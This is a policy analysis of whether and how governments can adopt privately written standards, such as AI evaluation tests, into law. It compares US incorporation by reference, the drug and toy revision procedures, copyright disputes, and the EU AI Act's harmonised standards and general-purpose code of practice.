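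## Can the law adopt standards written by private bodies?

A government that wants to test frontier models needs test methods, and it can borrow them from a private body. The usual legal device is incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document binding by citing it in a statute or regulation. Much American building law works this way. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which a private organisation wrote. That code in turn cites standards from ASTM International, a non-profit that writes technical standards for many industries, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). Builders in Philadelphia must therefore follow text that no legislator wrote and that the city's law does not reprint.

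A legislature could adopt an AI evaluation standard in the same way. It would also have to decide what happens when the private body revises that standard.

### Static and dynamic adoption

Static adoption makes one dated edition of a standard binding. Under dynamic adoption, the binding edition is always the current one, so the law changes whenever the private body revises its text.

Federal agencies may use only static adoption. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation to the approved edition. The eCFR, the code's online version, requires the agency to give the standard's title, date and edition and explain where people can examine it and get copies. The Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation. To move to a newer edition, the agency must amend its rule, normally with notice and comment.

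This limit exists mainly because people can comment only on a text that exists. If a regulation automatically adopted future editions of a standard, a private committee could change companies' duties without giving notice, answering objections or defending its reasons in court. Judges might also consider this an unlawful transfer of government power to a private body.

The drawback is that old editions stay in force. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten ASTM standards in the 2018 building code that became the subject of a lawsuit, but the older versions remain law wherever that code applies. A building standard may still be good after eight years, but an AI test can become useless within a year if every new model passes it.

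Congress can make other arrangements by statute, and Van Arsdale and Frazier point to two, one for drugs and one for toys.

### The Pharmacopeia

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines drugs to include anything recognised in the official United States Pharmacopeia or its supplements. A private non-profit organisation publishes the Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for the identity, strength and purity of medicines. When that organisation adds a substance, the substance becomes a drug under the Act without a vote in Congress or a new regulation.

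Courts have been wary of reading the definition literally. In 1975 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to treat a home pregnancy test as a drug merely because the official compendia listed some of its ingredients. The judge reasoned in part that Congress may not hand lawmaking to a private organisation.

The Act also relies on the Pharmacopeia for quality. A medicine sold under a listed name is adulterated if it falls below the published standard, unless the label plainly states the difference. But if the government finds one of the Pharmacopeia's tests inadequate, it must tell the organisation, and it must write its own test if the organisation doesn't fix the existing one within a reasonable time.

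An AI statute could borrow this backstop even if it didn't adopt future editions automatically. The Pharmacopeia had been in use since 1820 when federal law began to rely on it, for imported drugs, in 1848. No body that writes AI evaluations has a record like that, so Congress would have less reason to trust future editions of those evaluations before seeing them.

### The toy procedure

In 2008 Congress made ASTM's toy safety standard mandatory and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission how to handle revisions:

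1. ASTM notifies the commission of a revision.
2. The commission has 90 days to tell ASTM that the revision does not improve safety. If it does so, the existing standard stays in force.
3. If the commission does not object, the revision becomes a federal safety standard 180 days after ASTM's notice.

The commission can also accept only part of a revision. When ASTM dropped the section on toy chests from its 2008 edition, the commission kept the earlier section in force. The 2023 edition of the toy standard became mandatory in April 2024 through this procedure.

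This is a compromise between static and dynamic adoption. A named edition is always in force and an agency can block a bad revision, but if the agency does nothing, the privately written revision becomes law. Congress also told the commission to write its own stricter toy rules where they would further reduce the risk of injury.

### What the toy procedure would do for an AI test

Suppose Congress adopted a private standard for testing whether models help novices build biological weapons, and copied the toy procedure for revising it. That procedure's 180 days would be quick for a legal process, but AI time horizons could still grow about threefold in that time.

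Most of the delay would come earlier, while the private body wrote its revision. ISO usually takes about three years, so with six months for the toy procedure the total would be 42 months. With an ordinary rule, the total would be 54 months if the agency took 18 months, the Department of Transportation's average. The toy procedure would therefore save less than a quarter of the time. If the private body could revise its test in six months, the totals would be 12 and 24 months, and the procedure would save half. Congress would save much more time by choosing a body that revises quickly than by shortening the agency's review.

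An AI regulator would also face a harder question than a toy regulator does. Toy regulators have injury records and can usually tell whether a part is small enough to choke a child. An AI regulator would have 90 days to judge whether a new test catches dangerous models better than the old one, perhaps with a staff as small as CAISI's. If it ran out of time, a weaker test could become law without anyone in government approving it.

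Approval by silence does prevent an administration that dislikes AI regulation from freezing the test simply by leaving the agency short of staff. Congress could keep that advantage by letting a revision take effect without the agency's response if it only tightens the standard, such as one that lowers the maximum danger score allowed on the same test. Any other revision would need the agency's signed approval. That would include replacing one test with another, because experts could reasonably disagree about which was stricter.

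The procedure for toy standards starts only when the private body proposes a revision. For AI, Congress could add the Pharmacopeia's backstop with a firm deadline. If the agency reported that a test no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, the private body would have, say, 60 days to replace it. If the body missed the deadline, the agency would write its own test, so it would need to be able to.

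### How private bodies agree, and who can afford to join

ISO's members are national standards organisations. They nominate experts, who draft a standard in a working group. A committee revises the draft, and the national members vote on it. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it.

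ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo show that this can give a minority little protection. If campaigners and other civil society groups made up 15% of participants and most of them objected, the rest could still declare consensus after a genuine attempt to meet their concerns. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of stakeholders, which would prevent this but also give each group a veto.

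Taking part in standard-setting is expensive even where anyone may join. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists who can answer every proposal and submit many of their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign group employs an expert at $160,000 a year, including overheads, who spends a quarter of their time on a single standard. Over three years the group would spend $120,000 on that standard, before travel. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but many charities could not.

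Federal policy nonetheless favours these bodies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. That office's Circular A-119 implements the policy and lists the features a consensus body should have: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

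The policy lets agencies reject inadequate standards and gives no automatic preference to those published by industry groups. The Frontier Model Forum, a small alliance of leading developers, would probably fail the balance requirement because its members are the companies the rules would cover.

Mueller and Yoo answer the objection that companies can capture standards bodies by pointing out that companies dominate government rulemaking too. They cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They concede that corporate influence may be stronger in a standards body, where companies help make the decision instead of lobbying those who make it. They think rivalry between chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers limits the danger. That is plausible for technical formats, where these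 companies often want different things, but many of them would prefer the looser rule on how much risk the public should bear.

### Paying to read the law

Many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards, so a company or citizen may have to buy part of the law. In the infant bath seat case, an expectant mother objected to having to pay for an ASTM standard that the rule incorporated, but she sued too late.

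Agencies must make the standards they incorporate "reasonably available", but not necessarily free. Many standards bodies now let people read such standards online but charge for printing or downloading. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) traces four decades of litigation over whether this access is enough. In 2002 one federal appeals court held that model building codes enter the public domain when a town adopts them as law. Two other courts had let private authors keep their copyright, and one of them worried that non-profit bodies would stop writing standards without that protection.

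The Supreme Court said in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) that "no one can own the law", but its rule covers only works that judges and legislators create as part of their official duties. Private standards bodies have therefore generally kept their copyright, but they have lost much of their power to enforce it.

The main case is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2023. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, had posted standards online for anyone to download. The court held that copyright's fair use exception covers the non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law. It upheld a ruling that allowed the group to post 184 of the 217 standards in dispute. The judges accepted that free copies would probably reduce demand, but found the evidence of lost sales unclear.

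Later rulings have mostly gone the same way. In 2024 a California court declined to decide before trial whether UpCodes, a company that posts building codes, could rely on fair use against a fire safety body, and the parties settled. In April 2026 another appeals court found that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use against ASTM, although UpCodes is a business with paying subscribers. Anyone with a free UpCodes account can read the standards, and the court reasoned that a person needs the whole text to comply with the law.

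That ruling only denied ASTM a preliminary injunction, and the financial question remains open. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the judges did not know how much of ASTM's revenue came from selling standards that are part of the law.

Congress is considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let a body keep its copyright in standards incorporated into law if it made them free to read online. An earlier version failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed in the House in 2024, and senators from both parties introduced a new one in March 2026 (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act*, 2026). Pauley testified for the National Fire Protection Association that copyright pays for work that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund. ASME (2026), the mechanical engineers' society, opposes the bill because it would force non-profit bodies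 to give their work away. Venneri, its general counsel, told the House Judiciary Committee that a single rule for every body would favour some business models over others.

Free access matters for an AI standard because journalists, academics and small developers would want to read the standard a model had passed. But if standards bodies sell fewer copies, they may depend more on membership fees from companies, which would make capture by those companies more likely. Congress could avoid that by paying standards bodies for public access whenever it makes a standard binding.

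Unlike building codes, AI tests can become unreliable once published, because developers could train models on the questions. Some questions about pathogens would also be dangerous to publish. The law could require the body to publish the method, the scoring rules and the pass mark, while the agency kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly. Citizens could then argue about the level of risk without seeing the questions.

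### The AI standards available to adopt

Mueller and Yoo's 2025 survey found dozens of AI standards and several groups writing more. Most covered terminology, management or fairly narrow technical subjects.

| Document or body | What it provides | Does it set a testable limit on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for a company's system of managing AI, which an outside auditor can certify | No; the company sets its own risk criteria |
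| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary advice on identifying, measuring and managing risks | No; it leaves risk tolerance to the user |
| IEEE 3129 | Tests of how robust image recognition services are | No; it covers a different kind of system |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks for performance and safety | No; its main safety benchmark grades how often chatbots give hazardous answers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers' shared practices for frontier models | No; members keep their own thresholds |

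ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to adopt, because auditors already certify companies against it. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own performance and correct failures. Two developers could both be certified even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. A law that required certification might improve how companies are run, but officials could not use it to decide when to block a model.

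MLCommons comes closest to setting a pass mark. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades a chatbot's answers to a large set of test prompts, and MLCommons keeps the official prompts private. Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with other current models, so a good grade can mean only that it is safer than its rivals. The benchmark also counts bad answers without measuring whether they would help someone carry out an attack.

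None of these documents sets a testable safety level for frontier models, and the law can't incorporate one by reference until someone writes it. Agreeing on a number would be difficult because developers' cyberattack thresholds differ widely and the evidence on biological weapons is limited.

### What a voluntary standard loses when it becomes law

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as a realistic "second-best" choice, and much of their case depends on the standards staying voluntary, so that companies can try rival standards and drop the poor ones. Bluetooth once looked likely to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. If a statute had required Bluetooth, the two might never have competed.

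Governments have also backed the wrong standard. In the 1980s, many supported a set of computer network standards that ISO had carefully planned. The ISO standards proved too complicated and lost to the internet protocols that engineers had already built and tested. An AI test could fail in the same way if a committee wrote it before anyone knew whether it predicted real danger, and it might leave officials falsely confident in the meantime.

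It would be sensible for Congress to adopt the test into law only after several developers and at least one outside laboratory have used it and got consistent results. But Congress can't wait indefinitely, because a developer that voluntarily adopts a strict safety test may only delay its own product, whereas a device maker that adopts Wi-Fi gains customers.

Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt demanding standards to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. The threat of regulation works only if companies believe it, and Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. According to ARI, leading developers have already retreated from or worked around their own commitments. Even a modest statutory duty to test would make the threat more credible, and it could allow any of several sound methods.

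### Who decides what is "widely accepted"?

The FRONTIER Act uses a looser technique than incorporation. The U.S. House text would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Auditors would have to follow "generally accepted" auditing practices. The bill defines neither phrase. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

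This wording can stay current without amendment, and it doesn't give one private body a monopoly. It also means Congress doesn't have to choose a standard when no good one exists, though someone still has to apply the wording.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would be the first to decide which practices count as accepted, when it wrote its framework. Its annual auditor would check whether the company had followed that framework, not whether the framework reflected accepted practice. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would have to address every item that the bill lists for frameworks, so they could specify which practices count. If they didn't, a judge might have to decide in a lawsuit over penalties of up to $1 million a day, probably after hearing from experts who had worked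 for the developers.

"Widely accepted" is also an odd test for an industry with so few members. If three companies lead the field, two of them might make a practice widely accepted by adopting it, or end its acceptance by dropping it. Where the leaders each do something different, as with cyberattack thresholds, the test may require nothing.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. The owner argued that few tugs carried radios, but an American court held him liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI statute could apply the same principle by requiring reasonable precautions and treating accepted practice only as evidence of what is reasonable. A developer could not then defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors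 used the same one.

American public companies must follow "generally accepted accounting principles", and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, decides whose principles qualify. The commission recognises a private board but can overrule it. A 2002 law requires public companies to pay fees that fund the board, so it doesn't depend on selling copies of its standards or on donations from the companies whose accounts it affects.

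No comparable board exists for frontier AI, but the Under Secretary could begin with a list of recognised standards. The Food and Drug Administration has kept one for medical devices since 1997. The agency recognises all or part of a standard, and a manufacturer can show that it meets a legal requirement by using a recognised standard or by other means. It can withdraw recognition when a standard goes out of date. An AI list could work similarly if the statute authorised it, and each entry could name a dated edition and give the reasons for accepting it. Developers would know which tests were sufficient, and the public would know which official had accepted them.

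## What has Europe learned from relying on standards and codes?

The European Union has used an official list of recognised standards since 1985. Legislators write short "essential requirements" into a law, for example that a toy must not choke a child, and private standards bodies supply the technical detail. The AI Act applies this method to AI for the first time. For the most capable models, it relies on a code of practice, which is a newer tool. By late 2026 the code had been in use for more than a year, while most of the standards were still unfinished.

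### How the AI Act divides the work

The standards cover "high-risk" systems, which can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps to run a power grid. The Act requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. It doesn't set a required level of accuracy. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that providers have to reduce the remaining risk to a "reasonable" level, which depends on the state of the art.

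General-purpose models, including frontier models, have their own chapter in the Act, and the code of practice explains how to comply with it. Lawmakers meant the code to serve until standards were ready. But according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for these models.

Standards and codes also have different legal effects. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator has to show that the system breaks the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service says that only harmonised standards bring this benefit. CSET therefore overstates the reward for signing the code when it describes it as a presumption of compliance.

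### From request to presumption

In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes most of the standards route. With the votes of the standards bodies added, it runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised European bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which work together.
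2. The bodies accept the request and pass it to a technical committee. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.
3. Experts draft each standard in a working group.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone may comment and the national standards bodies vote.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
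7. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard deals with, as the European Commission states in its amended request. A company that follows the logging standard still has to show that its data are good enough.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell explain that companies nearly always use them because proving compliance with the Act another way costs more and takes longer. For certain high-risk systems, following the standards also lets a provider assess its own product instead of paying an outside assessor.

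### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and moved the deadline to August, but they missed that too.

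The committee's size probably made the work harder. It had over 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee, according to *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026). The experts had to agree on texts by consensus, and many of the subjects had no settled practice to write down.

Existing international standards also turned out to be less useful than they looked. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 seemed a natural basis for the Act's requirement of a quality management system. The European Commission found it unsuitable because it deals mainly with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The standard also describes how a company should run itself, whereas the Act regulates products. European experts therefore had to write a new standard. An American agency could make the mistake the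 Commission avoided if it relied on "widely-accepted" international practices without checking what they were for.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. These findings were useful but came late, only two months before the first deadline.

### The October 2025 shortcut

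CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the texts "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

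When the standards bodies skip the formal vote, they don't deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. Even if a trade union finds a serious flaw, the standard might be published and gain legal effect before anyone corrects it. American interim final rules have the same weakness, but in Europe the Commission can still refuse to recognise a bad standard.

National standards bodies objected, including some European members and the American body, which works with them through ISO. Hennessy and Mügge, citing reporting by the news service MLex, say the decision paused the normal consensus process and damaged trust between the European committee and its international counterpart. They call the measures unprecedented. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, that the enquiry would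 remain open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A thousand experts had failed to finish on time, and companies faced legal duties in August 2026 with no agreed way to meet them. But standards bodies' claim to legitimacy depends heavily on consensus. A small group that finishes a text for everyone else looks more like an agency, except that it has no duty to answer comments before the rule applies.

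### The law waits for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties themselves. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the proposal as it stood in March 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules would start twelve months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

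That design would have given a private committee considerable influence over when an Act of the elected legislature took effect. The duties would have begun sooner if the experts agreed sooner, so a company that wanted more time would have had a reason to keep arguing. The Commission could have limited this by confirming that guidance was good enough, and the final dates would have prevented an endless delay.

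Parliament and the member governments agreed to use only the fixed dates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported on 10 July that both had formally approved the law. The law delayed the start for recruitment tools and similar systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products got an extra year.

The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Niestadt reports that business groups mostly supported more time, and some telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. Consumer groups and other campaigners opposed the delay. The savings estimate does not include harm to people, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects during those 16 months.

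Legally, a regulator could have enforced the Act's essential requirements without the standards and let courts work out what they meant. Legislators understandably decided that this would be unfair to companies, but it meant that when a private standards body missed its deadline, the requirements were delayed too.

### What is finished

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came about 41 months after the first request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The table shows this alongside the status of the other drafts, which Danish Standards reported in July.

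| Standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Terms and categories (prEN 18288) | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
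| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Enquiry over; experts working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | With the Commission; public enquiry expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | With the Commission; public enquiry expected in September 2026 |

In late October the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed every standard except the one on quality management as under development, so the target of late 2026 looks out of reach for several of them. The quality management draft went to enquiry in about November 2025 and reached the Official Journal nearly a year later. If the bias standard entered its enquiry on schedule and took as long, it would be ready around August or September 2027. Recruitment companies would then have about three months to apply it before their duties began. Skipping the formal vote might save a couple of months,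 but a bad enquiry result would cause a delay of about the same length.

### Who writes the standards

Furendal reported that more than half of the committee's members represented corporate interests, but the European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

The two claims may cover different people at different times, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answered it. The "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients. Nobody outside the committee can easily check which claim is right. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and that the members' list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

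The weaker interests do have a real presence. Four organisations with a special status under EU law follow the work, and the EU helps to pay for them:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant a year, for all its standards work |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

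Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. The union confederation runs a task group on inclusiveness. But the grants total about €4.2 million and have to cover every kind of product, from toys to lifts. The organisations told evaluators that the length and cost of the process still held them back.

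They also can't vote. Since a 2022 amendment to the EU's standards law, only national standards bodies may decide on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had worried that multinationals had gained too many votes, especially at ETSI, the third European standards body, which was not given the leading role on AI. The change limits direct corporate voting, though company employees can still shape a country's position through its national body.

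### A right to read the finished text

EU courts treat harmonised standards as more than private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone used in an Irish building, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects.

The court drew a further conclusion on 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards body's commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling, though it did not abolish copyright in standards. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

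The ruling gives citizens a firmer right than Americans have won so far through fair use, but the European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, the right now covers the quality management standard but none of the drafts. The Commission also says it must refuse access to minutes and other preparatory papers, because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, but they can't see which company proposed a clause or what the experts rejected.

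### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had been asking about this secrecy since late 2024. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent.

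The group then asked for the minutes of a JTC 21 working group and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not receive minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. Yet it later told the Ombudsman that five officials from its AI Office had logins to the committee's online folders. The public's right of access under EU law covers only documents that an institution holds, so it doesn't reach papers left on a private platform, whether or not anyone intended this.

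The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 after a complaint from the group (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). Seven months later, she wrote to the Commission's President that the 2024 ruling had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

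The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions. Clearing the Commission of breaking its obligations is a lower bar than showing that the public gets a fair view of how experts write the rules.

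### The Commission moves closer

The Commission has involved itself far more than usual in these standards because they are politically important. Seven of its officials take part in JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They attend working groups, explain the Act and point out where a draft departs from it. The Commission also assesses the finished AI standards itself, whereas for most products it relies on outside consultants.

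According to Hennessy and Mügge, the EU needs the experts' knowledge, but choices about bias and safety are too political to leave to them. The EU has several ways to influence their work, including its requests, its grants, and its power to refuse to cite a standard. They argue that the Commission has recently come close to taking over the process. If pressure from the Commission led to the October 2025 shortcut, that would be an exceptional interference in a private body, but Hennessy and Mügge don't establish that it did. Much of their evidence on what happens inside the committee comes from ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers can't check.

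The paper warns that heavy interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. That is a fair worry if companies and other countries accept the standards because they trust an independent process. From a voter's point of view, though, an official who answers to elected institutions has a better claim to decide a question about rights than a consultant whose clients are unknown. But the officials exercise their influence in closed meetings. If the Commission wants a clause changed, it could publish its reasons in writing so that the public could hold it responsible.

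### Can a standard settle a question of rights?

The AI Act is the first EU law to use product standards to protect fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards can't fully do this. An engineer can test whether a toy releases small parts, and the answer will be the same in every home. But whether an AI system violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and a judge ultimately has to decide.

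Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and by the employer's measure 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would recommend 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To recommend 40% of each group, it would have to reject at least 10 qualified men and recommend at least 10 unqualified women. It is plausible that a fair tool should recommend exactly the qualified people, and also plausible that it should recommend the same share of each group, but no tool can do both here. A court would also ask whether the employer's measure was fair and whether the job required it. The answers might differ between a fire service and an insurance office using the same software.

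The Commission's checklist for standards makes the problem harder because it calls for tests that are reproducible and objectively verifiable, and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The experts could meet these criteria by setting a maximum gap between the two groups, but they would then be deciding how much inequality is acceptable.

Standards still have a good defence, part of which Gornet and Maxwell accept. They can promote good practice without certifying that a system respects rights. A standard could require the company to measure both kinds of fairness, record the results for different groups and explain which it chose. A rejected applicant would then have better evidence and could still sue under equality law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. Courts also act slowly and usually after the harm, whereas a developer needs to know what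 to test before it sells the product.

Product safety has always required value judgements too, such as how small a risk of choking is acceptable. But people broadly agree about choking, and they don't about fairness. For disputed questions, the reply works only if the standard is limited to measurement and the legislature or a court makes the final judgement. Even then, a company would probably advertise compliance as proof of fairness.

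### The code of practice

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code for general-purpose models. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. About 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. The first meeting took place on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by ten weeks, but finished the code in just over nine months.

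Participants did not have equal influence. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised as privileged access. The chairs had a practical reason to listen to the developers, who had information the drafters needed and whose signatures the code depended on. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, but had no vote on the code, protested that the latest draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

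The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member governments, approved the code quickly. They found it adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties it explains took effect. The Act also allows the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU by a formal legal act, but the Commission did not use that power at that time.

More than two dozen companies had signed by that time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

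The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers to inspect and fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is a modest start, but no European regulator has yet been able to do the same under the standards for high-risk systems.

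The code still leaves much to interpretation. Under one of its commitments, developers divide responsibility for serious risks among people who oversee the risks, own them, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, uses a legal analysis and a detailed checklist to explain what that one commitment requires. Companies now have a statute, a code explaining the statute and a report explaining part of the code, each further removed from a vote than the one before.

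### What the Commission can do itself

The Commission can update some parts of the AI Act itself. It can raise or lower the 10^25 compute threshold by delegated act to keep pace with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, though it may not alter the Act's essential elements. It can also revise the benchmarks and other indicators it uses to judge a model's capabilities.

Changing the threshold would still take about four months, even if the drafting took no time. The Commission consults national experts and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. Parliament and the member governments then have three months in which either can block the change. That is much faster than any of the AI standards so far, and the public knows who made the decision.

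For technical detail, the Commission can fall back on writing "common specifications", which bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Article 41 of the Act allows this in several situations, including when a standards body misses its deadline or fails to deal properly with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also list no suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has to consult an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society, and representatives of the member governments vote on the text. A provider that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

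The missed deadlines met the first of these conditions in 2025. Even so, the European Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. It wanted to keep the standards bodies' expertise and the consensus behind their work, and officials who wrote a replacement would have faced the same unsolved technical problems. But a fallback puts pressure on a standards body only if the body believes someone is prepared to use it. The legislature eventually moved the deadline, which removed much of the pressure.

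### Which route was faster, and which more open?

| | Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Committee experts appointed through national bodies | 13 independent experts chosen by the AI Office |
| Who took part | Over 1,000 registered experts | About 1,000 participants |
| Time to a usable text | 41 months for the first standard | Just over 9 months |
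| Who approved it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |
| What outsiders could read | Drafts at the enquiry stage; no minutes or list of employers | Three full drafts and the final text |

The code was clearly faster. Part of the difference arises because the Commission requested standards before the Act was final, so the count for standards starts earlier. But even counting from the Act's publication in July 2024, the first standard took 27 months, nearly three times as long as the code.

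The code was also easier to write than the standards. It applies to a small number of wealthy companies, while the standards have to suit thousands of providers selling everything from exam software to medical devices. The code also leaves its hardest question to developers, who still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A committee could finish a bias standard much sooner if it let every company choose its own limit.

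The code's development was easier for the public to follow than that of the standards. Anyone could read each draft, see what had changed, and find out who was drafting it. Standards go through more formal checks at the end, including national votes and the Commission's review, but outsiders see little of the bargaining before that. Elected legislators had no vote on the text of either the code or the standards.

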